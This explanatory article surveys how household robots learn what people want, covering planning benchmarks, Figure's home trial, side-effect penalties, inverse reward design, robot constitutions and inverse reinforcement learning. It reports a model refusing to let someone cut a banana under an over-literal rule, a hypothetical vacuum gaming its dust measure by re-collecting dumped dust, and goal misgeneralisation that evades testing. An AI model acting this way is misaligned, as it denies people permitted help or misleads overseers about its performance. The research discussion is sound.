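- In the last condition, the researchers told the model the true preference.

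They measured error as edit distance, the number of steps that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for the choice preferences and 36 for the order preferences. The main experiments covered only these two groups. The figures for three of the models are:

| Model and input | Preference about | End-to-end | Two-stage | Told the preference |
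| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, written log | Choice | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, written log | Order | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Choice | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| EILEV, video | Choice | 12.88 | 12.89 | 11.18 |
| EILEV, video | Order | 33.10 | 33.03 | 26.57 |

For choices, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro match the test's prediction for a specification failure almost exactly, with about 98% of their error disappearing once they are told what the person wants. EILEV, an older model built to learn from first-person video, loses only 13% of its error, so most of its error comes from planning, and a fuller description would help its owner very little.

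The results for order preferences are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which attributes the failure largely to learning the preference rather than to planning. These models also struggle with long plans, however the task is described. GPT-5.5's average error is 21.92 steps. It falls by 9.44 steps when the model first states its guess about the preference (the two-stage condition), and by another 2.71 when the model is told the correct preference. The remaining 9.77 steps are nearly four-fifths of the error in the two-stage condition.

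The 9.44 steps disappeared without any new information about the person, since the model had the same recordings in both conditions. Given recordings of someone who washes fruit before cutting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often went straight to the cutting when it planned end-to-end. It was much more likely to include the washing after stating that the person goes to the sink before using the knife. The test counts these errors as specification failures because the right description removes them, but an engineer could also remove them by getting the model to make better use of the evidence it already has.

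Xu and colleagues checked that the language models had understood the literal instructions. The plans addressed the stated objective more than 95% of the time, regardless of the hidden preference. Nearly all of them would have passed an evaluation based only on whether the apple was prepared.

Xu and colleagues also scored the guesses separately. Working from written logs, GPT-5.5 identified the right choice preference 92% of the time and the right order preference 78% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, scored 63% and 52%. Without the recordings, GPT-5.5 still identified 82% of the choice preferences, since general knowledge offers a reasonable default for where food goes, but only 19% of the order preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to the difficulty of turning video into words. That seems plausible, but no model in the comparison worked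 from both video and logs, so part of the gap could come from the models themselves.

All the numbers here come from simulated homes and preferences that the researchers wrote. They also gave each model three relevant recordings, which a real household robot would have to find among months of memories. The spreads beside the average errors are too wide to be ranges over three runs, which is what the paper calls them, so small differences between the strongest models mean little. The large differences between conditions are much more reliable.

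### How skilled are the robots when the job is clear?

The models in that experiment never had to grip anything, and measuring physical skill requires real robots in real rooms. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn that a robot may fail easily in practice at a task that looks solved in a demonstration. A trial in unfamiliar homes is therefore more useful than a promotional video.

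In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published such a trial for Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its human-shaped robot. The robot worked in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that it had never entered. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out the rules, which Figure fixed before the trial began:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each.
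- To fold a towel, it had to bring the four corners to within an inch of each other in at most three minutes.
- To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the cover, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Attempts counted as failures if the robot only partly finished the job or if a person stepped in for safety.

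These rules make it fairly clear what counts as success, so most of the 183 failures were probably capability failures. But the all-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look less capable than its individual movements do. If a robot dealt correctly with each of 14 toys 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would clear the whole room in only about 56% of attempts. An attempt that left one toy on the carpet would count as a failure, though the owner might be quite satisfied with it.

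Figure also trained a comparison robot with the same task recordings, network design and training settings, but without its large collection of videos of human behaviour. That robot succeeded in 9% of attempts, or 8.3% in Levi's account. Both robots had the same description of the job, so the gap between 9% and 56% is a difference in skill. The Preference-based Planning experiment instead kept the planner the same and changed only the information it had about the person.

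Figure ran the trial itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no outside researchers have reviewed the results. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. The trial also can't show whether a household wanted its toys in that basket, or wanted them put away at all while a child was still playing with them.

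Other measures mix the two kinds of failure. In Butter-Bench, published in October 2025, Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum that helped deliver butter around an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people controlling the robot. Finding a route to the kitchen takes skill, but another task required the robot to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter before driving off. A robot could fail that task because it didn't know it was supposed to wait. We can't tell from the total score how many of the missing points a better description would recover.

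### Would a badly specified robot ever get good at cleaning?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a house-cleaning robot to question the idea that skill and good goals come separately. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, published the long interview in which he made the case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

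1. A simple hand-written reward, such as one for minimising dust, will not produce good house-cleaning. A robot that cares only about dust might throw out a valuable object because it is dusty.
2. Developers do not have enough suitable recordings for a robot to learn the job by imitation.
3. Existing ways of learning a reward from people's judgements are probably not good enough either.
4. So nobody can build a robot that cleans houses well until someone finds better ways to convey what people want.

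Garfinkel thought it more natural to conclude from the first step that there will be no highly capable house-cleaning robots until researchers make progress on alignment techniques than that the world will fill up with powerful and destructive dust-minimisers. A developer who sees a simulated robot tearing up cushions to get at the dust inside won't put it on sale. On this view, poor specification looks like poor capability because the product is late, limited or needs a human pilot.

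Part of this argument is true by definition. If cleaning a house well includes leaving the cushions whole, a robot that tears them up does not clean well, however little dust it leaves. Evidence can test the other part, which is that developers will notice bad specifications and hold the robot back.

Tau's service fits that claim quite well. Its robots can push a vacuum, but the company sends them out with people who decide where to push it. The second step of the argument, though, is out of date. Garfinkel mentions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he recorded the interview about a year before its release, so the argument is from around 2019. Figure now collects about 35 minutes of new video of human activity every second, according to Levi, and the resulting gain from 9% to 56% came with no change in the task descriptions. Skill can evidently improve a great deal while the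 specification stays the same, at least for jobs with a clear finish, like folding a towel. Figure's trial gives little evidence about much less definite jobs, like cleaning a living room to one family's satisfaction.

The Preference-based Planning results are harder to reconcile with Garfinkel's argument. The strongest models plan almost perfectly for choices when they are given the preference, but without it they still produce a competent plan, one suited to a different household. Here the models became skilled at planning before they understood what the person wanted. The consequences are mild, such as an unwashed apple or eggs in the wrong cupboard. The owner might well call the robot bad at its job, but these mistakes wouldn't stop a company from selling it.

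Goal misgeneralisation is a bigger problem for the argument, because the developer sees nothing wrong. A vacuum that is quiet only when the curtains are closed would pass every test in homes where people close the curtains to sleep. The company would sell it without knowing about the fault, which would first appear in a customer's home. Garfinkel's argument depends on the fault appearing during development, and it works best for faults that are as frequent and obvious as torn cushions.

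The Roomba is the longest-running test. When iRobot put it on sale in 2002, it could not recognise dog mess and had no rule against driving through it. The company still sold it in large numbers for nearly two decades before the j7+ appeared. The incomplete specification didn't keep it off the market, because on most days there was no mess on the floor, and owners made up for what the machine lacked. The 74-year-old woman in Ajaykumar and Huang's study cleared objects out of her vacuum's way and decided when it should run, and iRobot's 2016 advice left dog owners to choose a safe time.

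## Why not write the whole task down?

Owners of robot vacuums already write down more than "vacuum the living room". Most current machines come with an app where owners can draw zones on a map, set a schedule, choose a suction level and decide how the robot treats carpet. With each setting, the owner answers one or two of the nine open questions in advance.

| Setting | What it settles | What it leaves open |
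| --- | --- | --- |
| No-go zone | Which parts of the floor to stay out of | What to do when the fragile lamp has moved |
| Schedule | The day and hour of each run | Whether anyone is asleep at that hour |
| Suction level | Power, and so roughly how loud | How much dust may remain |
| Carpet rule | Whether to avoid carpet or use more power on it | Whether this particular rug has loose tassels |

These settings work well for wishes that depend on a place or a set time. But the woman who didn't want her vacuum running when the kids were around could use a schedule only if she knew when they would come. Some apps can start the vacuum once everyone's phone has left the house, but small children don't carry phones. Her exception for a lot of tracked-in dirt would need a second rule and a threshold for "a lot".

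Engineers have also tried to answer "how clean?" precisely. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes test methods for household cleaning robots, and the version amended in 2022, IEC (2022), describes how to measure the characteristics that matter to users. According to iTeh, an online seller of standards, the tests cover dust on hard floors and carpets, larger debris, fibres in carpet, crossing thresholds, coverage of a realistic room and energy use. The contents page of IEC (2020) shows that a laboratory must first control the lighting, the air and the state of the battery, among other conditions.

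Such tests let two laboratories compare robots on the same scale, and an owner could in principle ask for 95% of the dust to be removed. But the document contains no performance or safety requirements, so it sets no passing score. One of its measurements is the weight of collected dust, which Russell and Norvig's imaginary vacuum could inflate by dumping its bin and collecting the same dust again. A laboratory can use that measurement safely because its staff lay the dust themselves and the robot isn't rewarded for the result.

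The 2020 edition dropped the 2014 edition's box test and extended the straight-line tests to other kinds of debris. Even specialists working on one machine and one chore had to revise their account of good cleaning after six years.

### Why the list has no end

Suppose an owner could describe any moment at home with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dog is indoors. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, and stating the right behaviour for each would take about 12 days at one second each. General rules would shorten the work, since a single rule such as "never run while someone is asleep" covers half of the situations. It is harder to account for a relevant fact that nobody thought to include in the 20.

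Lawyers and economists have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes the ideal as a complete contingent contract, which specifies what to do in every circumstance, and adds that attempts to write one come out complex and strange. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a badly specified reward function resembles an incomplete contract. Nobody writing either one can foresee every situation, and contracts between people are usually, perhaps necessarily, incomplete.

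People nevertheless hire cleaners with agreements only a few sentences long. If the agreement doesn't mention the lamp, the cleaner still steers around it, because both sides share norms about other people's belongings. If the cleaner breaks it anyway, a court can decide what the agreement implied and who pays. The written contract can be short because these norms and institutions fill in what it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can reproduce the human thinking that connects a short contract to such norms and institutions.

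The comparison isn't exact, because much of contract theory deals with workers who cut corners for their own benefit, and a robot vacuum has no such motive. But the robot also lacks the conscience and reputation that can lead a human cleaner to do good work under a badly written contract.

A robot that simply applies each rule won't look for a hidden point in it, as Grice's listeners would. Its designer can therefore add hundreds of rules without misleading it, but they still won't cover every situation.

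### Telling the robot to change nothing else

Instead of listing everything the robot must leave alone, a designer can add one general rule: do the job and change as little else as possible. In a reward function, the rule becomes a penalty:

total reward = task reward − λ × (side effects),

where λ sets how heavily side effects count. The designer then has to define a side effect. Comparing the room with how it looked at the start would penalise the robot for crumbs that a child dropped in the meantime, so the usual comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

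One approach measures what the robot's action has made impossible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) starts from how easily the robot could get from its present state *s* to some other state *x*:

R(*s*; *x*) = max E[γⁿ].

Here *n* is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the robot's possible policies. A γ slightly below 1 makes slow journeys count for less. As γ approaches 1, R becomes the best achievable probability of ever reaching *x*. The relative reachability penalty compares the state *s* after an action with the state *b* after doing nothing:

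d(*s*, *b*) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(*b*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0),

where N is the number of possible states. Only losses count. "Stepwise" means that the robot makes a fresh comparison at every step, with *b* as the result of pausing for that step.

Suppose a room has four possible states, in which the floor is clean or dirty and the lamp is whole or broken. The robot can clean the floor, tip the dust back out and break the lamp, but it can't mend the lamp. With γ = 1, cleaning the floor incurs no penalty, because all four states remain reachable. Breaking the lamp makes the two whole-lamp states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The designer doesn't have to mention the lamp in the reward, but the robot's model of the room has to include it.

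Listing every state of a real living room is hopeless. Attainable utility preservation instead asks how an action affects the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, with later rewards discounted, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. With one natural choice of scale, the reward becomes

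R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀).

Suppose the auxiliary goals are lighting the corner and reaching the kitchen, worth 8 and 5 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the lamp cuts the value of lighting the corner to 0, for a penalty of 8/13 of λ. Vacuuming around the lamp uses some battery and lowers the value of reaching the kitchen to 4, for a penalty of 1/13 of λ. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses, so the robot is also penalized for gaining power over the room.

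The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the owner wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated ones still produced cautious, effective behaviour. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the original paper on the method, a robot that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to write down. The tests used small grid worlds, where an action has few consequences and the program can learn them all. A robot in a home would need to predict that a lamp will break if knocked over, without ever having knocked one over.

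### When the change is the point of the job

Cleaning a floor changes the room, so these penalties can discourage the task the owner asked for. In the four-state room, cleaning had no penalty only because the robot could tip the dust back onto the carpet. If the robot has a bin that locks, it can't return to either dirty-floor state after cleaning. The penalty for cleaning is then 0.5, the same as for breaking the lamp in a dirty room, and the penalty for doing both is 0.75.

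A designer can reply that the task reward only has to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the room holds 10 g of dust, worth one point per gram, with 0.1 g of it behind the lamp, and count the floor as clean once the other 9.9 g are gone. Cleaning around the lamp beats doing nothing if λ is below 19.8, and beats breaking the lamp if λ is above 0.4. The designer can start with a high λ, at which the robot stays in its dock, and lower it until the robot does useful work, which happens while λ is still well above 0.4.

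The margin depends on how much there is to vacuum. If the room holds only 0.3 g, with the same 0.1 g behind the lamp, the two limits meet at 0.4. No value of λ works then, because the robot breaks the lamp below 0.4 and does nothing above it.

Another reply is to exempt the changes that the task requires by comparing only states with the same amount of dust. This solves the problem in the example, but in a real home the designer would also have to exempt changes such as moving a chair a few centimetres or using electricity. The designer therefore still needs a list, but it is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong, and a missing entry makes the robot too cautious rather than destructive.

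Neither reply helps with harms that leave no physical trace. A vacuum that runs at three in the morning can wake the household and still have every object back in its place by breakfast, with every state of the room still reachable. The relative reachability penalty would be close to zero, despite the lost sleep.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also take account of where its reward function came from. A designer writes a reward, watches the robot in a few test flats and adjusts the numbers until the robot behaves well there. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot should treat the adjusted reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in the context of those flats. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), restates the underlying assumption that the designer knows the true reward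 only implicitly and picks a written one that leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the method to Grice's account of conversation, with the designer as the speaker. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" probably doesn't mean all of them, because they could easily have said "all". By the same reasoning, a designer who saw the robot bumping into table legs and didn't penalise it probably doesn't mind the bumping. But if the test flats had no loose papers on the floor, we can't infer anything from the designer not mentioning them.

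Let *v* be the weights that the designer wrote and *w* a candidate for the true weights. Let φ(*v*) be the feature totals (so much dust, so many bumps) that result in the test flats when the robot follows *v*. The posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after seeing the written reward, is

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) / Σᵤ exp(β *w*·φ(*u*)).

P(*w*) is the prior, the probability the robot gives *w* before any evidence. The product *w*·φ(*v*) is how good the behaviour resulting from *v* would be if *w* were the true reward. The sum runs over every reward *u* that the designer could have written, so *w* gains support when *v* does well under *w* compared with the alternatives. β is the designer's skill at writing rewards, and at β = 0 the written reward has no influence.

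An example with invented numbers shows what the robot does and doesn't learn. In the test flats, a reward for dust alone leads the robot to collect 10 units of dust and bump into table legs five times. A reward for dust minus bumps, which is the one the designer wrote, leads it to collect 9 units without any bumps. The example uses β = 1.

- If bumps don't really matter, the behaviours are worth 10 and 9, and the designer would write the second reward with probability e⁹/(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or 27%.
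- If each bump really costs 1, the behaviours are worth 5 and 9, and the probability is e⁹/(e⁵ + e⁹), or 98%.

Starting from even odds, the robot should now believe that bumps matter with a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.27), or about 78%.

Suppose sucking up a pile of papers also has three possible true values: −10 if they are somebody's tax records, 0 if nobody cares about them, and +10 if they are litter. The test flats had no papers, so each behaviour there scored the same under all three values. The terms therefore cancel, and each value keeps its prior probability of one third, even though the written weight on papers was zero.

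In a new home, papers lie on part of the floor. The robot collects 10 units of dust if it drives through them and 8 if it drives around them, with no bumps either way.

| True value of sucking up the papers | Through the papers | Around them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| +10 | 20 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 8 |

A robot drives through if it follows the written reward literally. It also drives through if it maximises the average reward over its beliefs, because averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference preserved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a cautious planner, which goes around because it picks the route with the best worst case.

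This caution depends on how the designer defines the features. Suppose the robot counts papers left on the floor instead of papers sucked up. Driving through now scores 10 under every candidate, while driving around scores 18, 8 or −2. Driving around now has the lower worst-case score, so the robot drives through, even though its beliefs haven't changed. Measuring every outcome from the starting state fixes this, because leaving the papers alone then counts as zero. In the paper's tests, measuring from the average features seen in training worked best, but that wouldn't help here because the test flats had no papers to leave.

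### Testing the idea, and what it costs

In the tests, the robot had to reach a target in a grid world named Lavaland while keeping off the grass. The training maps contained only targets, dirt and grass, but the new maps were 5% lava, which the written reward didn't penalise. In the simplest version, where the robot had a feature for lava, the cautious planner reliably went around the lava, while the planner that took the reward literally often drove into it.

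Another version simulated specification gaming. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but one of them registered lava as the target. The robot couldn't tell from the training maps which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious robot headed for the place where both sensors detected a target.

The harder versions removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square. The method still helped when the reward applied directly to those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target. A vacuum whose software recognises only carpet, hard floor and dirt would have the same problem with papers. If the software labels them as dirt, the robot has nothing unfamiliar to be cautious about.

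No human designer took part. The researchers drew some of the written rewards at random and chose the others themselves, and they left the study of how real people make mistakes to future work. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward close to the true one.

The practical drawback of this caution is that the robot also avoids pleasant surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. For a vacuum, the equivalent is unfamiliar dirt. If the test flats never had a Christmas tree, a cautious robot may steer around the pine needles in January, when the owner most wants it to work.

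More test homes would reduce both problems. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one underlying reward. Suppose the designer had also worked on a flat that was laid out like the new home and had papers in it, and wrote a reward that sends the robot around them. By the same formula, the probability that papers are precious would rise from one third to about 89%. The designer still has to think of papers, but doesn't have to find a weight for them that works in every home.

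### Written rules for robots run by language models

A designer who can't express a rule as a weight may be able to express it in English. Robots controlled by large language models can take written rules in their prompts, and researchers call a set of such rules a constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write constitutions for *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

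The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's judgments about which instructions are undesirable match people's. Some of its questions started from photographs of ordinary homes and offices taken by robots and people doing chores. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the picture. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. Other questions came from hospital injury reports.

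To find gaps in the rules, a model generated a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule and repeated the process. For instance, the law that a robot may not injure a human would forbid life-saving surgery, so the model amended it to require the robot to minimise harm. Five rounds raised one 32-rule constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%, but made it about 11 times as long. Ten rounds on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics lowered agreement from 75.1% to 67.7%.

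Those percentages average an ordinary condition, in which the model judged normally, and an adversarial one, in which it was prompted to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. The adversarial condition shows how much of the judgement comes from the written rules. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary | Adversarial | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
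| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is 84.3%, for a constitution as long as a short novel. But nearly all of its advantage over having no constitution comes from the adversarial condition. In ordinary use it gains about four points, and the two-line constitution does slightly better. That gain is uncertain because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule. Writing more rules seems to add little for a household robot whose model already has decent judgement, and the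 long list is useful mainly when that judgement has gone wrong.

Rules written in English can also be taken too literally. One generated constitution includes the rule "obtain consent before performing any actions", which would make a vacuum ask permission before every action. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that a robot must use common sense to interpret the one it has. They also want people to review and edit the rules for each setting, which is easier with 32 rules than with 300,000 characters.

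A clear rule can still fail if the robot can't apply it to what it sees. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which includes 164 pictures, each paired with a written physical limit. One limit allows a robot to lift up to 10 kg with one arm, requires both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and forbids anything heavier. The model must point to the objects that the robot may lift. Models available in September 2025 broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases and had the most trouble judging what a particular gripper can hold. The description was complete, so by the test in the previous section these are capability failures. More thinking time reduced them, as did training on examples of reasoning through the limits.

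Those models only had to point, whereas the simulated robots in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) had to act. The paper reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks robots' actions against formal safety rules at each moment of a run. In the household simulator RoboCasa, 38% to 56% of the runs that completed the task broke at least one rule. Even an incomplete set of written rules can therefore reveal failures that a task-completion score would miss.

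Google DeepMind's latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot by calling other programs. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new robot-directing model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. This is Google's own evaluation, and the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), still forbids safety-critical uses, including those where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property.

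## What can a robot infer from what people do and how they keep their home?

Most people who own a robot vacuum have also vacuumed by hand. Anyone watching them could have learned preferences they would never think to put in a command, such as using a lower setting while the baby sleeps. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour approximately maximises it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it.

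### From behaviour to a reward

The usual method has four steps:

1. The designer chooses the features φ, such as dust left and noise made.
2. The designer assumes that the person's reward is linear in those features, meaning that it is a weighted sum θ·φ with unknown weights θ.
3. The designer assumes a model of how the person chooses. In the noisy-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which counts the reward it brings now and the reward it is likely to lead to later.
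4. A program searches for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable.

In symbols, the noisy-rational model is

P(*a* | θ) = exp(Q(*a*; θ)) / Σₓ exp(Q(*x*; θ)),

where Q is the value of an action and the sum runs over every action *x* the person could have taken. The exponential allows for mistakes, but makes expensive ones rare. Someone choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth one point more, and over 99% of the time if it is worth five points more.

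In the vacuum example from the first section, the robot can learn about the unknown weight *w* on noise from the setting the owner chooses. The quiet setting leaves 5 more units of dust than full power and makes 15 fewer units of noise, so it is worth 15*w* − 5 points more than full power. The robot starts by thinking that three values of *w* are equally likely, and then sees the owner choose the quiet setting.

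| Weight on noise, *w* | Value of quiet minus value of full power | Chance that she picks quiet | Belief after seeing her pick it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 52% |

One choice is enough to show that the owner cares about noise. When there are many features, the program can't try every combination of weights, so it adjusts them gradually. With the best weights, a simulated owner leaves as much dust and makes as much noise, on average, as the real one did.

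### Why one demonstration fits many rewards

The same table shows that the robot can hardly tell a weight of 0.5 from a weight of 1. A weight of 100 would have fitted just as well, because owners with any of these weights would pick the quiet setting.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why a behaviour may fit infinitely many rewards. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. And what the person did may be optimal under two quite different rewards, as with the weights of 0.5 and 1.

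The noisy-rational model rules out a constant reward, because someone with one would act at random, and careful vacuuming doesn't look random. It only partly settles how much the person cares. Designers often write the model as exp(β θ·φ), where θ is how much the person cares about each feature in φ and β is how consistently they act on what they want. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions, so a person who cares a lot but acts inconsistently can look just like one who cares less and acts more consistently.

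A different choice can settle what the first one left open. Suppose the machine also has a night setting, which leaves 10 more units of dust than quiet but makes 15 fewer units of noise, and the owner still picks quiet. An owner with a weight of 1 would do that less than 1% of the time, so the robot should now be over 98% sure that the weight is 0.5. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this for behaviour that is random in a similar way. Watching the same person in sufficiently different environments reveals the reward up to a constant. So does watching them under two different discount factors, which set how much they value later rewards compared with immediate ones.

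But the robot may not need to know the exact weight. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the rewards consistent with what the robot has observed may lead to the same outcome. If the vacuum has only full and quiet settings, weights of 0.5 and 1 both lead the robot to choose quiet. The difference matters once the owner buys a vacuum with a night setting.

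A household robot sees few demonstrations, and most of them take place in one home. It can also reduce the ambiguity by combining different kinds of evidence, since *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that one kind may supply what another lacks. The obvious evidence to combine with a demonstration is what the person says while giving it.

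### Choosing the details that matter

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to carry a coffee mug across a table, past a laptop and a person. Someone who guides the arm along a curve around the laptop may want the mug kept away from the laptop, or close to the person, or both, or may simply prefer curved paths. If they also say "stay away", the words don't identify what to avoid, but combined with the curve they suggest the laptop.

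The system uses two language models and then a learning program:

- GPT-5 gets the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. It completes the instruction in a way that explains the difference, for example as "Stay away from the laptop".
- GPT-4o, an older model, gets the completed instruction and a description of the 19 numbers that represent the scene, such as the positions of the arm and the laptop. It marks each number 1 if it matters for the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. These marks are the mask.
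- The program learns a reward from the demonstrations, with a penalty if the reward depends on a number marked 0.

The program minimises

(misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (change in reward when an irrelevant number changes).

It measures the second term by adding random noise to one irrelevant number at a time. Because this term is a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a single wrong mark could then stop the reward from ever depending on the laptop's position.

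In simulation, the researchers used five features: the angle of the mug, and distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A simulated person could like, dislike or ignore each one, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where the person ignores everything. They scored a learned reward by how often it ranked two new paths in the same order as the true reward. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that simply feeds the instruction into the reward model, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

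Hwang and colleagues then tried commands with a piece missing, such as "Stay close" or "Table". GPT-5's suggestions included the correct completion 76.4% of the time. Completing the instruction made the masks more selective. The share of marked numbers that mattered rose from 53% to 71%, while the share of important numbers that were marked fell from 91% to 88%. On new preferences, the full system scored 21.4% higher than the earlier method trained on the incomplete commands. That comparison somewhat favors the full system, because the researchers ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate round. Each command also concerned only one feature.

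For a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the true reward of the path the system chose and that of the best path available. Regret was 44.8% lower than with the earlier method when GPT-4o made the masks and 59.4% lower with perfect masks, so errors in the masks reduced the improvement.

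MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the arm also wiped a table and handed over a bag of chips while keeping its distance from the person. The mask can currently select only from numbers that someone has already listed. The team plans to add cameras so that the robot can pick out relevant objects itself.

A language model can also explain why a person behaved differently on two occasions. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person teaches a robot to throw away a can in two scenes with different objects lying around. The instruction is the same, but the person takes a different route in each. GPT-4 suggests preferences that could explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If one is clearly the most probable, the robot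 adopts it; otherwise, it asks the person. The researchers tried the method in simulation, with human users, and on a Spot robot.

### When the demonstration leaves something out

All of this assumes that people demonstrate everything they care about. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup level and not think about the laptop. Over four demonstrations, the cup might pass 10, 50, 25 and 70 cm from the laptop. A robot could reasonably conclude that the distance doesn't matter, and then carry coffee over the keyboard.

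Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with this by giving each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path)).

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature *i*, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations fit any value of θᵢ equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help the robot estimate θᵢ, since the person will keep concentrating on the cup.

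Their system looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. Variation in distance to a laptop can't be compared directly with variation in the tilt of a cup, so the researchers first simulate people who do and don't attend to each feature, and record how much it varies in each case. A language model can also remove features that hardly anyone would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations with that in mind. The learning program relies on the new demonstrations for distance to the laptop and on the original ones for everything else.

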